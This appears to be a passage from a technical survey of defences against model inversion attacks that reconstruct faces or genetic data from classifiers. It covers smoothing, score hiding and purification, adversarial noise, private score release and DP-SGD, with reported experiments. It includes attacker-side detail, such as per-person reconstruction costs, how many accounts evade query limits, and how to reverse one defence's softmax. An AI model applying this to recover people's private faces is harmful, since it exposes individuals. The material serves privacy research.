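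Smoothing comes with a theorem. If the winning label has a probability of at least p_A under the noise, and every other label has at most p_B, then the released label is the same for all images within a distance

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. The service can only estimate the probabilities from its N copies, so the statement may fail with a small probability α. The paper turns this into a privacy guarantee by means of a game. An attacker picks two images within R of each other, a coin toss decides which one the service classifies, and the attacker sees the label and guesses. With probability at least 1 − α both images have the same label and the attacker can only guess blindly. The chance of guessing right is therefore at most 1/2 + α/2, or 50.5% for α = 0.01.

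This guarantee protects the image in the query. It would suit a case where a health service recommends insulin, and an onlooker who sees the recommendation and knows the rest of the patient's record tries to work out the patient's age. In a similar experiment with insurance records, smoothing widened the range of ages compatible with the answer from 23.5 to 30.0 years, while accuracy fell from 100% to 84.2%. A model inversion attacker writes the queries and already knows their contents, so hiding them gives no protection. Only an experiment can show whether smoothing disrupts the attacker's search.

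The certified distances are also much smaller than the distance between two visibly different faces. With σ = 0.05, and with 90% of the noisy copies labelled "Anna" and 10% "Bea", R is 0.064. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly over the 12,288 numbers in a small colour image alters each number by about 0.0006, a seventh of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

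The experiment used BREP-MI with its recommended settings against the first 100 people in a CelebA classifier. The service always returned a label and certified nothing, so that the attack could not fail merely because the service refused to answer. With 100 noisy copies per query, the results were:

| Noise σ | Accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 73% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
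| 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |
| 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |

At σ = 0.10, attack accuracy fell to 4%. At σ = 0.08, going from 10 copies to 100 raised classification accuracy from 78.3% to 81.6% and lowered attack accuracy from 12% to 8%. With 100 copies, however, every query requires 100 classifications instead of one.

Two other defences did worse in the same test. Replacing the label with a random one about 5% of the time left attack accuracy at 71%. Networks trained with DP-SGD, at privacy budgets in the millions, classified with 97.3% accuracy when attack accuracy was 44%, but only 61.7% when it was 17%.

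These accuracy figures probably make the defence look better than it is. They come from 1,000 photographs, one per person, all of which the undefended network labels correctly. The set therefore excludes photographs that are difficult for the network, whose labels noise is most likely to change. Like an output filter, the defence also fails if the parameters leak.

The most serious gap in smoothing is that, as *Robust Privacy* concludes, it is not designed to stop an attacker from copying the classifier. In the paper's test, an attacker trained a copy of a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier from its labels. The copy got worse as σ rose, but so did the smoothed classifier. LOKT starts by making such a copy, so it would probably get past smoothing, but BREP-MI is the only inversion attack in the paper's experiments.

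### What a reconstruction costs

For most people on a short list, hiding the scores makes reconstruction more expensive but does not prevent it. Commercial face recognition services charge a tenth of a cent or more per query, according to *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). At a tenth of a cent, the 60,000 queries of a full BREP-MI run cost $60 per person, and LOKT's copy costs about $12,700, or $13 for each of the 1,000 people. Li and colleagues also built SMILE, an attack that uses scores. It trains a substitute on 2,500 scored pictures and refines each face with another 1,000 queries, so reconstructing a single person costs $3.50. Hiding the scores makes the attack perhaps four to seventeen times as expensive per person, but the sums remain small for anyone with a strong motive.

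Query limits can be a real obstacle to these attacks. At 1,000 queries a day from one account, a BREP-MI run takes two months and building LOKT's copy of the model takes 35 years, although an attacker with many accounts could shorten both. A provider can also look for suspicious patterns in the queries. BREP-MI sends batches of 32 closely related faces, which should be easy to notice. LOKT's queries are varied faces spread over the whole list, so they look more like ordinary traffic.

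Hiding scores protects best when the classifier recognises many people. Without scores, BREP-MI and LOKT both need at least one picture that the classifier assigns to the target. Li and colleagues drew 20,000 faces from a generator trained on CelebA and submitted them to a ResNet-50 that recognises 8,631 people. Two thirds of those people never came up as the top answer. A more varied generator, trained on FFHQ, still missed 54% of them. Neither attack can start on the people who were missed. Scores give an attacker information about them, because a person who never ranks first may still appear in second or eighth place. SMILE uses this by weighting its training according to how often each person appears among the ten highest scores. A service that releases ten ranked scores therefore exposes many more people than one that releases a single name.

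Li and colleagues attacked this long list using only labels. They targeted 49 of the people whose names had come up most often, rather than everyone, with 2,500 to 20,000 queries in total and no further search. Attack accuracy ranged from 16% to 59%, depending on the target network, the generator, the substitute and the number of queries. On the ResNet-50 with the CelebA generator, 2,500 labels gave 22% accuracy on these people, while SMILE, which used scores and 1,000 extra queries per person, reached 44% on people who had not been selected for being easy to attack.

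Who is exposed depends only partly on the attacker's public photographs. Li and colleagues listed the 300 most exposed people once with the CelebA generator and once with the FFHQ generator, drawing 40,000 faces each time. The lists shared 63 names, compared with about ten expected by chance. A classifier's owner can find these people before an attacker does by feeding it generated faces and counting the names it returns.

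## Adding designed changes to the scores: purification, adversarial noise and private release

An owner who wants clients to have some idea of the classifier's confidence can alter the scores instead of hiding them. The label depends only on which score is largest, so every score can change as long as the same class keeps the highest one. Suppose a photograph of Anna produces the scores in the first row of this table and the service releases those in the second.

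| | Anna | Bea | Carl | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Released scores | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Both rows add up to 1 and Anna has the highest score in each, so the change does not affect test accuracy. The original scores show that the face looks somewhat like Dora's, which would help someone trying to draw it. The released scores suggest a resemblance to Bea instead. Anna's score could be anything from just over 0.20 to 1.00.

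An attacker can also use only the top label. BREP-MI and LOKT do this, so they work as well against altered scores as against a service that releases no scores. At best, altering the scores protects people as well as hiding the scores would, while still giving clients some useful information.

The experiments on altered scores use a different attack, the trained inversion network, which reconstructs a submitted photograph from its score vector. Most of them measure inversion error, the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and the reconstruction. A higher error means a stronger defence. The scale depends on how each team encodes pixels, so errors can be compared only within one study. A real attacker sees only the altered scores and would train the network on those, so testing with a network trained on the original scores makes the defence look stronger than it is.

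Clients need calibrated scores: about 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 should be right. Studies of these defences tend to report distortion instead, the distance between the original and released score vectors. More distortion does not always mean worse calibration. For example, temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number, distorts the scores but can improve their calibration. *Confidently Wrong* (Zhang and Lan, 2026) uses this method to test how confidence affects inversion.

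### Purification

*Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2020) passes every score vector through a second network, the purifier, which makes the vectors less varied. If two photographs of Anna score (0.60, 0.05, 0.06, 0.20, 0.09) and (0.75, 0.02, 0.10, 0.03, 0.10), a purifier that replaced both vectors with their average would release (0.675, 0.035, 0.08, 0.115, 0.095) each time, and an inversion network would have to draw the same face for both photographs.

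The purifier is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. It learns to reproduce the original scores, and the compression removes detail. The owner can also train it against an inversion network, updating the two in turn. The inversion network learns to reconstruct photographs, while the purifier learns to increase that network's error and keep its own output close to the original scores. This trains the purifier against an attack that adapts to it, although a real attacker may use a stronger network.

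Yang, Shao and colleagues report that purification raised inversion error up to fourfold, while test accuracy fell by less than 0.4% and the distortion stayed below 5.5%. Two later teams rebuilt the purifier to compare it with their own defences, and their results differ widely. Wen, Yiu and Hui applied it to a face classifier and a digit classifier in *Defending Against Model Inversion Attack by Adversarial Examples* (2021). Ye, Shen and colleagues applied it to ten-class classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 in *One Parameter Defense* (2022).

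| Test | Images | Test accuracy, before and after | Inversion error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | FaceScrub | 81.52%, 69.71% | 0.0126, 0.1256 |
| Wen and colleagues | MNIST | 98.96%, 96.67% | 0.0096, 0.0544 |
| Ye, Shen and colleagues | MNIST | 99.63%, 99.55% | 0.935, 0.925 |
| Ye, Shen and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 92.73%, 92.65% | 0.708, 0.693 |
| Ye, Shen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 81.63%, 81.56% | 0.392, 0.403 |

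Wen and colleagues had to reimplement purification without published code, and their version lowered accuracy on faces by almost twelve points. Reconstructions from the purified scores looked more like average faces but kept features prominent enough to identify someone. In the other team's tests, purification hardly changed the reconstruction error, which even fell slightly on digits and clothing. This makes sense for digits, because an average 7 resembles most 7s, so an inversion network loses little when the scores no longer distinguish one 7 from another. Faces vary more, so that detail matters more for them.

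Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Purifier*, developed the idea further, mainly as a defence against membership inference. A classifier is usually much surer about its training photographs than about new ones. Purifier reshapes all scores to look like the scores of new photographs. Its main part, the reformer G, receives the score vector F(x) and the predicted name l, compresses them, adds random noise to the compressed version and rebuilds a vector. The team trained G on photographs that the classifier had not seen, by minimising

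average of [ R(G(F(x), l), F(x)) + λ · H(G(F(x), l), l) ].

R is the distance between the rebuilt scores and the original ones. H is the cross-entropy, which penalises rebuilt scores that no longer favour the name l, and λ sets the weight of H.

On FaceScrub, Purifier raised inversion error from 0.0114 to 0.0454, while test accuracy fell from 77.68% to 77.52%. The test was realistic in that the inversion network was trained on the altered scores, using CelebA photographs. When the service released only the name, the error was 0.0420. The network thus got about as little from the purified scores as from the name alone, which is close to the best that a label-preserving defence can do.

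It is less clear whether the purified scores are more useful to clients than the name alone. Yang, Wang and colleagues do not report a calibration error. The reformer copies the pattern of scores on unseen photographs, which should keep the top score about as trustworthy as before, but its random noise and bias towards typical vectors could make strong matches harder to tell from weak ones.

Purifier has other drawbacks that test accuracy does not measure. To hide which photographs were in the training data, a second component deliberately gives some of them the wrong name, the classifier's second choice. The share it mislabels equals the gap between training and test accuracy, which is about 22% on FaceScrub, or some 6,700 of 30,000 photographs. The component recognises a photograph only if it is virtually unchanged, so it does not mislabel new pictures of the same person. Purifier also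 needs training photographs that resemble the classifier's own data. Training the face classifier's reformer on CIFAR-10 pictures reduced test accuracy to 40.05%. Answering a query with Purifier took 18 times as long as with the classifier alone.

Yang, Wang and colleagues also limit their claim to attacks that try to reconstruct a particular photograph. They explicitly exclude attacks such as MIRROR, which search for the typical face of a person the classifier recognises.

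### Noise that misleads the inversion network

A small, carefully chosen change to its input can mislead a neural network badly. The input of an inversion network is the score vector, which the defender controls. Wen and colleagues use this to formulate the defence as an optimisation problem:

maximise R(x, A(y + e)) over e, subject to ‖e‖ ≤ ε, with the same top name and valid scores.

Here x is the submitted photograph, y its score vector and e the noise. A is an inversion network that the defender trains on public pictures as a stand-in for the attacker's, and R is A's reconstruction error. The parameter ε caps the distortion and is unrelated to the privacy budget.

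The defender adds the noise to the logits, because the softmax function turns any set of logits into valid scores. At each of ten steps, the defender computes how A's error would change with each logit, and moves every logit by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the error. If another name's logit is now higher than that of the original top name, the defender raises the top name's logit to match it. Suppose the logits are 2.0 for Anna and 1.5 for Dora, and a step turns them into 1.6 and 1.9. The defender then raises Anna's to 1.9. If the total change exceeds the cap, the defender scales it down. Halving it here would give 1.95 for Anna and 1.70 for Dora, so Anna would lead by half as much as she did originally.

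On FaceScrub, test accuracy stayed at 81.52% while inversion error rose almost twentyfold, from 0.0126 to 0.2453. This is nearly six times the error in the Purifier experiment when the attacker received only names, and the two experiments had similar baselines. An attacker who ignored the scores and drew an average face for each name would have done much better. The noise misled the inversion network but did not necessarily remove information about the face from the scores.

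That kind of protection weakens once the attacker expects the noise. When an attacker who knew the defence trained the inversion network on adversarial examples, the error fell to 0.0271. This is about twice the undefended figure but well below the error for names alone, so the network was again recovering the face from the scores. Wen and colleagues raised the error to 0.1657 by training their own stand-in network in the same way, and to 0.0562 by using larger steps, but both changes added distortion. They did not test either change against an attacker who had adapted to it.

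The study reports a distortion of 2.24 for the basic defence, measured as the sum of the absolute changes. Two valid score vectors can differ by at most 2 on this measure, so the figure probably describes changes to the logits. It does not show how much the defence changed the scores a client would see, and the study does not report a calibration error.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning*, object that adversarial noise targets a finished inversion network, while a real attacker builds the network from the scores the service releases. When they tested the noise on MNIST, attack accuracy, measured on digits instead of people, was 82.5%, against 94.8% without a defence.

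One defence tries to spoil the training of the attacker's inversion network. Each training step changes the network's weights in the direction that lowers its error on the attacker's pictures. The defender adjusts the released scores to align this direction with the one that would raise the error on the private photographs, by minimising 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two. Each step that seems to improve the network on the attacker's pictures should then make it worse at reconstructing private ones. The defender computes both directions on a stand-in network and keeps the highest-scoring name unchanged.

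The face experiment used images of 100 people from FaceScrub as private data and images of 100 others as the attacker's data. Test accuracy stayed at 94.82%. The protection depended heavily on whether the defender had correctly guessed how many blocks of layers the attacker's network had.

| Attacker's network | Defender's stand-in | Attack accuracy, undefended | Attack accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
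| 5 blocks | 5 blocks | 32.32% | 5.08% |
| 6 blocks | 5 blocks | 33.67% | 20.46% |
| 5 blocks | 6 blocks | 32.32% | 21.95% |
| 6 blocks | 6 blocks | 33.67% | 13.11% |

Adding one block to the attacker's network quadrupled the attack accuracy. A diffusion model, which differs more from the stand-in, lost even less attack accuracy. On MNIST, it fell only from 79.3% to 68.6% at a typical setting.

Clients would hardly notice this defence. The average distortion on FaceScrub was 0.0034, so calibration can barely have changed, although Zhou, Ye and colleagues did not measure it. Computing the distortion took 9.7 milliseconds per photograph, compared with 0.4 for classification. A second version altered only a small share of the score vectors but reversed the order of their scores. It lowered test accuracy by four points and left attack accuracy at 30%.

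The team also tested attackers who know about the defence, but these attackers only added random noise to the scores or passed them through another softmax. Both steps blur the scores further, and attack accuracy fell to 4.96% and 2.43% respectively. Rounding the scores before training would be a more promising countermeasure, because it would erase most changes as small as these. It would also erase some information about the face, so only an experiment could show which effect is larger.

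### Scores with a differential privacy guarantee

Ye, Shen and colleagues replace each score with a random value near it and prove that the result is differentially private. Their method has only one setting, ε, and does not change the classifier, unlike DP-SGD, which adds noise during training.

The method first ranks the scores and gives each one its own interval, which ends halfway to the scores on either side. For the scores 0.2 and 0.8, the intervals run from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1. Each interval contains five candidates, here 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for the lower score and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for the higher one. The method draws one candidate from each interval, favouring those close to the original score. Because the intervals do not overlap, the order of the names cannot change. Suppose the method draws 0.4 and 0.9. A second step makes the drawn values y′ add up to 1:

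z_i = exp(ε · y′_i / 2) / Σ_j exp(ε · y′_j / 2).

With ε = 0.1, the values 0.4 and 0.9 become 0.49375 and 0.50625. If the random draws did not change the scores, the five-name vector at the start of this section would become almost uniform, with about 0.204 for Anna and between 0.198 and 0.200 for each of the others.

Because the defence never changes the order of the scores, test accuracy was identical with and without it on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Membership inference on MNIST fell from 70.4% to 49.8%, no better than guessing. The defence was much less effective against inversion. With ε = 0.1, inversion error rose from 0.392 to 0.426 on CIFAR-10, but fell from 0.935 to 0.924 on MNIST and from 0.708 to 0.691 on Fashion-MNIST. Ye, Shen and colleagues argue that pixel error is a poor guide to what a person can recognise, and their printed reconstructions did become vaguer.

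They also tried to train the inversion network on the altered scores, but the training did not converge. Zhou, Ye and colleagues later ran such a test on five MNIST digits and measured an attack accuracy of 20.6%, where guessing would give 20%. Neither result rules out a better-prepared attacker, because the second step is not random and anyone who knows ε can reverse it. For example, the logarithm of 0.50625/0.49375 is 0.025, and multiplying it by 2/ε = 20 gives 0.5, the gap between the drawn values 0.9 and 0.4. The attacker could then train a network on values close to the original scores instead of nearly identical vectors, and the network would probably learn from them. This requires the service to release several decimal places.

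Ye, Shen and colleagues state that their privacy guarantee protects the score vectors, not the training data. The usual definition of differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one record. Their theorem instead compares two score vectors and shows that one is at most e^(k·ε) times as likely as the other to produce a given release, where k is the number of names. The classifier retains whatever it learned from Anna's photographs, and the theorem does not limit what a search for her typical face can find.

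Even for score vectors, the guarantee is narrow. The total budget k·ε grows with the number of names, k. With ε = 0.1, it is 1 for ten names but 53 for the 530 people in FaceScrub, which allows a release to be e^53, or about 10^23, times as likely under one vector as under another. The theorem cannot cover two vectors that rank the names differently, because they can never lead to the same release. The proof also requires each pair of neighbouring scores in the ranking to have the same sum in both vectors. If the lowest score rises by 0.01, the next must fall by 0.01, the one after that must rise by 0.01, and so on. With five names, three scores would rise and two would fall, so the total would be 1.01 instead of 1. The same problem arises for any odd number of names, so in those cases the theorem compares a vector only with itself.

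Repeated queries weaken the guarantee further. The method draws new random values each time, so an attacker who submits the same photograph often enough can work out the original scores. Ye, Shen and colleagues therefore cap the number of queries with the same photograph at

ε′ · (e^ε′ − 1) / (k·ε · (e^(k·ε) − 1)),

where ε′ is the total budget the owner will accept. For ten names, ε = 0.1 and ε′ = 2, this allows seven queries. The standard rule for differential privacy, under which budgets add up, would allow only two. The cap applies to one photograph and does not restrict an attacker who submits thousands of different pictures, as search attacks do.

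This design also harms calibration the most. Ye, Shen and colleagues advise a small ε when the classifier is sure and a large one when it is unsure, which lowers the confidence shown for strong answers and raises it for weak ones. A client who relies on a confidence threshold would then accept doubtful matches and reject good ones. Making a weak answer look certain also leaves little of the privacy guarantee. With scores of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, lifting the top score to 0.99 takes an ε of about 200, which puts the total budget at 1,000.

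### Noise on face embeddings

Many face recognition systems turn each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers like those used to compute feature distance, and compare it with a stored one instead of choosing from a fixed list of names. This lets people enrol without the model being retrained. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DiffMI*, note that commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Google store embeddings in this way. The private data in such a system are the enrolled users' faces, which need not have been in the training data.

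Embeddings are not safe to release. Wang, Wang and colleagues adjust the random input to a face-generating diffusion model until the embedding of the generated face matches the stolen one. They report success rates of 84% to 93% against recognisers meant to resist inversion. Unlike a list of classifier scores, an embedding has no top-ranked name that a defender can keep fixed while changing everything else. Recognisers match faces by the distance between their embeddings, so noise that hides the face also changes the match.

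Kaushik, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2025) measured this conflict in *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks*. To stop embeddings from revealing age, gender and ethnicity, they added Laplace noise, the standard choice for differential privacy. They scaled the noise to a privacy budget of at most 0.1 because larger budgets did not give full protection. One test used ArcFace, a widely used face recogniser, on photographs of 80 celebrities. They measured how well these attributes could be predicted by AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction.

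| | Identity accuracy | Gender AUC | Age AUC | Ethnicity AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 99.42% | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Laplace noise | 1.28% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Guessing among 80 people would be right 1.25% of the time, so the noise had removed the leak but also made the embedding useless for its main purpose. This happened because an embedding of length 1 with 512 numbers has typical entries of about 0.04, while at a budget of 0.1 the noise on each entry has a standard deviation of about 28, more than 600 times as large.

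The privacy guarantee is weaker than Kaushik and colleagues state. They scaled the noise to the largest straight-line distance between two embeddings, which is 2. Laplace noise must instead be scaled to the largest sum of absolute differences between their coordinates, which is about 45, so the real privacy budget is about 2.3 rather than the stated 0.1.

Kaushik and colleagues prefer encryption that lets a system compare embeddings without decrypting them. They shorten each embedding to 64 numbers, encrypt it and apply a hash, a transformation that is hard to reverse. Identity accuracy was 96.95% and all three AUC values stayed near 0.5, but a single comparison took about a second. The hash is meant to protect the embeddings if the decryption key leaks, but gender AUC was still 0.99 with the hash alone, so protecting these traits depends on keeping the key secret.

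## Differentially private training tested against inversion

Differentially private training limits how much any one training photograph can influence a classifier's parameters, so it can still protect against an attacker who has those parameters, whereas filtering the classifier's answers cannot. The usual method is DP-SGD, which *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still ranks as the dominant training-time defence against inversion, while noting that it often lowers accuracy. DP-SGD has done poorly in tests against inversion, mainly because it protects single photographs, while inversion recovers what all of a person's photographs have in common.

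### How DP-SGD trains a network

In ordinary training, a network processes a small batch of photographs, computes the gradient of its average error on them, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this thousands of times. DP-SGD, the method of *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), changes what happens within each step:

1. Draw a batch at random, so that every photograph has the same chance of being in it.
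2. Compute a separate gradient g for each photograph in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ·C to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters.

In a network with two parameters and a clipping limit of 1.5, clipping shrinks a photograph's gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.9, 1.2). A second photograph's gradient of (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, stays the same. The sum is (1.5, 2.0). With σ = 0.92, the noise added to each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.92 × 1.5 = 1.38. One photograph can move the sum by at most 1.5, so its effect is hard to distinguish from the noise.

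Each step reveals a little about the photographs in its batch, so the privacy budget grows with the number of steps. Adding up the budgets of thousands of steps would give a total too large to be useful. The accounting method in the 2016 paper gives a much smaller total by tracking how the random privacy losses of the steps combine and by taking into account that a photograph is absent from most batches. The owner chooses the clipping limit, the noise, the batch size and the number of steps, fixes δ, and calculates ε. The 2016 team used this method to train networks at single-digit budgets and described the loss of quality as modest.

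The guarantee covers an attacker who knows the training procedure and holds the parameters, and also one who sees only scores or labels, because nothing computed from the parameters can reveal more than they do. Batch normalisation, a common component, processes each photograph using statistics from the rest of its batch. This leaves no separate gradient for each photograph to clip, so *Robust Privacy* had to replace it with group normalisation, which processes each photograph on its own.

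### Warfarin doses and simulated patients

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues were the first to test differential privacy against inversion, in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), two years before DP-SGD. They attacked a linear regression that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose depends on age, height, other medicines and two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, and can differ tenfold between patients. The training data covered 2,644 patients and the validation data another 853.

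The attacker knows a patient's actual dose and some background, such as age and race, and wants to infer the patient's genetic variant. The attacker runs the model on every combination of the unknown values and compares each predicted dose with the real one. Combinations that fit the dose well and contain common values get more weight, and the attacker picks the variant with the highest total weight. Without any defence, this attack found the VKORC1 variant in up to 58% of cases, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. For CYP2C9, the attack did no better than guessing.

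Fredrikson and colleagues tested two differentially private methods. The functional mechanism adds noise to the coefficients of the error formula that the regression minimises. The other method adds noise to counts of patients in coarse categories and uses the noisy counts to generate artificial patients, whose data anyone can use to train a regression. For each method, they built 100 models at each of five privacy budgets from 0.25 to 100.

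With the functional mechanism at ε = 1, the attack predicted VKORC1 only five points better than guessing, and it did no better on training patients than on others. At ε = 5 it again did significantly better on training patients, and near ε = 20 it did almost as well as on the unprotected model. The artificial patients leaked more about VKORC1 than the private regression did at every privacy budget.

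To measure how private training would affect patients, Fredrikson and colleagues simulated a clinical trial. They drew patients from the validation group and set a starting dose for each by three methods: the standard fixed dose of 10 milligrams a day, the ordinary regression, and a private regression. They then used a physiological model to simulate 90 days of treatment with regular dose adjustments, and converted the resulting clotting measurements into risks of stroke, bleeding and death. At privacy budgets of 5 or less, private dosing was generally worse than the fixed dose, with risks up to 1.26 times as high. The private models improved on the fixed dose only at budgets of 20 or more, where they hardly protected the gene. Because the fixed dose uses no patient data and so leaks none, a clinic would have no reason to use a private model that did worse.

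These results come from simulated patients and methods available in 2014. *Approximating Functions with Approximate Privacy for Applications in Signal Estimation and Learning* reports that a newer private regression method outperforms the functional mechanism on data from the same warfarin consortium, so some of the loss from private training may have been avoidable.

Part of the drop in the attack's accuracy probably did not come from hiding who was in the training data. On the unprotected model, the attack was 22 points better than guessing, but only three points better on training patients than on patients the model had never seen. Differential privacy is designed to hide whether a particular patient was in the data, which accounts for roughly those three points. The rest of the leak came from the general relation between gene and dose, which also holds for patients outside the training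 data. To lower the attack from 22 points above guessing to five, the noise had to blur the same relation that makes the model useful for dosing.

### Handwritten digits

Tests on neural networks began with the MNIST digits. *GAMIN* (Aïvodji, Gambs and Ther, 2019) introduced a black-box attack that needs no public images and no knowledge of the target's structure. The attack trains two networks at once, a substitute that imitates the target classifier's outputs and a generator that learns to produce images the substitute assigns to the wanted class. It took about 320,000 queries per digit on average.

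Aïvodji and colleagues attacked a simple digit classifier trained with and without DP-SGD. The private version had ε = 2.9, δ = 0.00001 and a test accuracy of 89%, while undefended networks usually get about 98% of these digits right. Thirteen volunteers tried to name the digits in the reconstructions. For the unprotected network they were right 49% of the time, though all 13 recognised the 3 and only one recognised the 9. After a second survey on the private network, the researchers concluded that differential privacy had not stopped the attack.

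The automatic measurements support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. The substitute imitated the private network about as closely as the unprotected one, with fidelities of 0.74 and 0.73. The team had already found that a faithful substitute does not guarantee a recognisable digit, so the conclusion rests on the answers of 13 people.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to test DP-SGD on faces in their work on the generative attack, but they found it hard to train a useful face recogniser with a privacy guarantee and turned to MNIST. The private data were the digits 0 to 4, and the attacker's image generator learned from the digits 5 to 9. They trained with a clipping limit of 1.5, batches of 256 and 40 passes through the data. They varied only the noise, except that they also lowered the learning rate for the smallest privacy budget.

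| Noise multiplier σ | Standard deviation of the noise | ε at δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.694 | 1.04 | 9.89 |
| 0.92 | 1.38 | 4.94 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.98 |
| 28 | 42 | 0.10 |

The attacker received a digit with its centre blocked out and had to fill the gap. This is easier than reconstructing the whole digit, so Zhang and colleagues compared the attack with a method that fills the gap from public data alone. The attack was more accurate than this baseline at every privacy budget. Its accuracy barely depended on the budget and was higher at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 1.

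Zhang and colleagues suggest that limiting what a network can learn from single examples may push it towards the general features of a class, which inversion recovers. Another possible reason for the odd result at ε = 0.1 is the learning rate, which differed between the two budgets along with the noise.

The network can learn what a digit looks like despite so much noise because each batch contains many pictures of it. A batch of 256 pictures contains about 51 of each of the five digits, and each picture can pull the parameters with a strength of at most 1.5. If all the 3s pull in the same direction, their combined pull can reach 51 × 1.5, or about 77. Even at ε = 0.1, the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of only 42, and over thousands of steps the steady pull adds up while much of the noise cancels out. The noise still hides any single picture, which is the protection DP-SGD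 is designed to provide.

It is debatable whether the digit attacks violate anyone's privacy. The class "3" contains thousands of images by many writers, so a typical 3 reveals little about any one of them. The privacy risk is clearer when each class is one person, because a typical image of the class then shows that person's face.

### Faces

Learning faces with this noise is much harder. In a batch of 256 photographs drawn from 1,000 people, a given person appears in roughly one batch out of four, usually in a single photograph, so she usually has no more influence on the parameters than one photograph does. Noise that hides one photograph's effect in a training step therefore also hides most of what the network could learn about her from that step. Researchers who want a working face recogniser have to reduce the noise.

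*Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization* (Wang, Zhang and Jia, 2020) introduced MID, a defence that limits how much a network's output reveals about its input, and compared it with DP-SGD on faces. The team ran the white-box generative attack by Zhang and colleagues against VGG16 networks trained on CelebA. They tuned both defences to similar test accuracy, 81.4% for DP-SGD and 80.8% for MID. Reconstructions from the DP-SGD network kept many of the target person's facial features, while those from the MID network looked almost entirely different from the target person.

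Wang and colleagues do not state the ε behind the 81.4%, so this pair of networks is evidence about DP-SGD at a given accuracy but not at a given privacy budget. The ε was probably large, given the trouble that Zhang and colleagues had with faces. When Wang and colleagues varied the budget, every attack they tried worked better the more accurate the private network was.

They also compared how well the attacks recovered training photographs and other photographs of the same people. The results were similar, except that the generative attack on CelebA produced reconstructions somewhat closer to the training photographs, perhaps because that network had memorised more. On the whole, though, a person is exposed whether or not a particular photograph of theirs was in the training data.

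*Robust Privacy* (2026) reports the most recent test, which used a FaceNet64 network trained on 1,000 people from CelebA, with a clipping limit of 10 and noise multipliers from 0.01 to 0.05. In the BREP-MI test already described, DP-SGD lowered attack accuracy from 73% to 44% with little loss of test accuracy. Lowering attack accuracy much further greatly reduced test accuracy.

The privacy budgets in this test ranged from 3.25 million to 115 million. *Robust Privacy* acknowledges that its guarantees have no quantitative meaning, which it says is common in deep learning because small budgets ruin accuracy.

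Something other than the guarantee must therefore explain the drop from 73% to 44%. At a multiplier of 0.01, the noise on each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1, while one photograph's gradient can have a length of 10. The clipping, the noise or the switch to group normalisation may have left the network less well trained and harder to search. A network with group normalisation but without noise would have separated these causes, but the experiment did not include one.

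The paper attributes DP-SGD's weakness to its timing, since it acts during training while the attacker reads the model's outputs afterwards. That may partly explain the weakness against a label-only attack, but it does not explain the results of Wang and colleagues, whose attacker had the model's parameters and did not need its outputs. Both results fit the explanation that DP-SGD limits the wrong quantity, the influence of one photograph.

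### One photograph or a whole person

For a face classifier trained with DP-SGD, the protected record is one photograph. If Anna has 30 photographs in the training data, the guarantee makes the network almost indistinguishable from one trained on 29 of them, but those 29 also show her face. Zhou and colleagues point out more generally that differential privacy hides whether a record was in the training data, not the distribution the records come from.

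Under the group privacy theorem, a procedure that is ε-differentially private for one record is kε-differentially private for k records, because removing them one at a time multiplies k factors of e^ε. The CelebA benchmark has about 30,000 photographs of 1,000 people, or 30 per person. With ε = 1 per photograph, the guarantee for a person is only ε = 30, which allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of e^30, or about ten trillion. Adding one person's photographs could therefore make a practically impossible result nearly certain without breaking the guarantee. To get ε = 1 for a person, the model's owner would need ε = 1/30 for each photograph.

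That calculation assumes pure differential privacy. DP-SGD provides the weaker form with the extra term δ, and for that form the theorem also multiplies δ by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is about six trillion when k = 30 and ε = 1. A δ of 0.00001 then becomes much greater than 1, so the bound rules out nothing.

None of this proves that an attack will succeed, since a weak guarantee only fails to exclude one. Wang and colleagues tried to establish something stronger. They consider a guessing game in which someone receives either the real classifier or one trained on data where faces and names are unrelated. Let g be the best possible chance of telling which it is. They prove that an inversion attacker's advantage is at most 2g − 1, which is zero when g is 1/2. The two training sets differ in all n records, so differential privacy guarantees only, leaving δ aside,

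g ≤ e^(nε) / (e^(nε) + 1).

To keep this near 1/2, ε must shrink faster than 1/n. For 30,000 photographs, ε would have to be far below 0.00003, which is too small for useful training. Wang and colleagues conclude that differential privacy cannot prevent inversion while keeping the classifier reasonably accurate.

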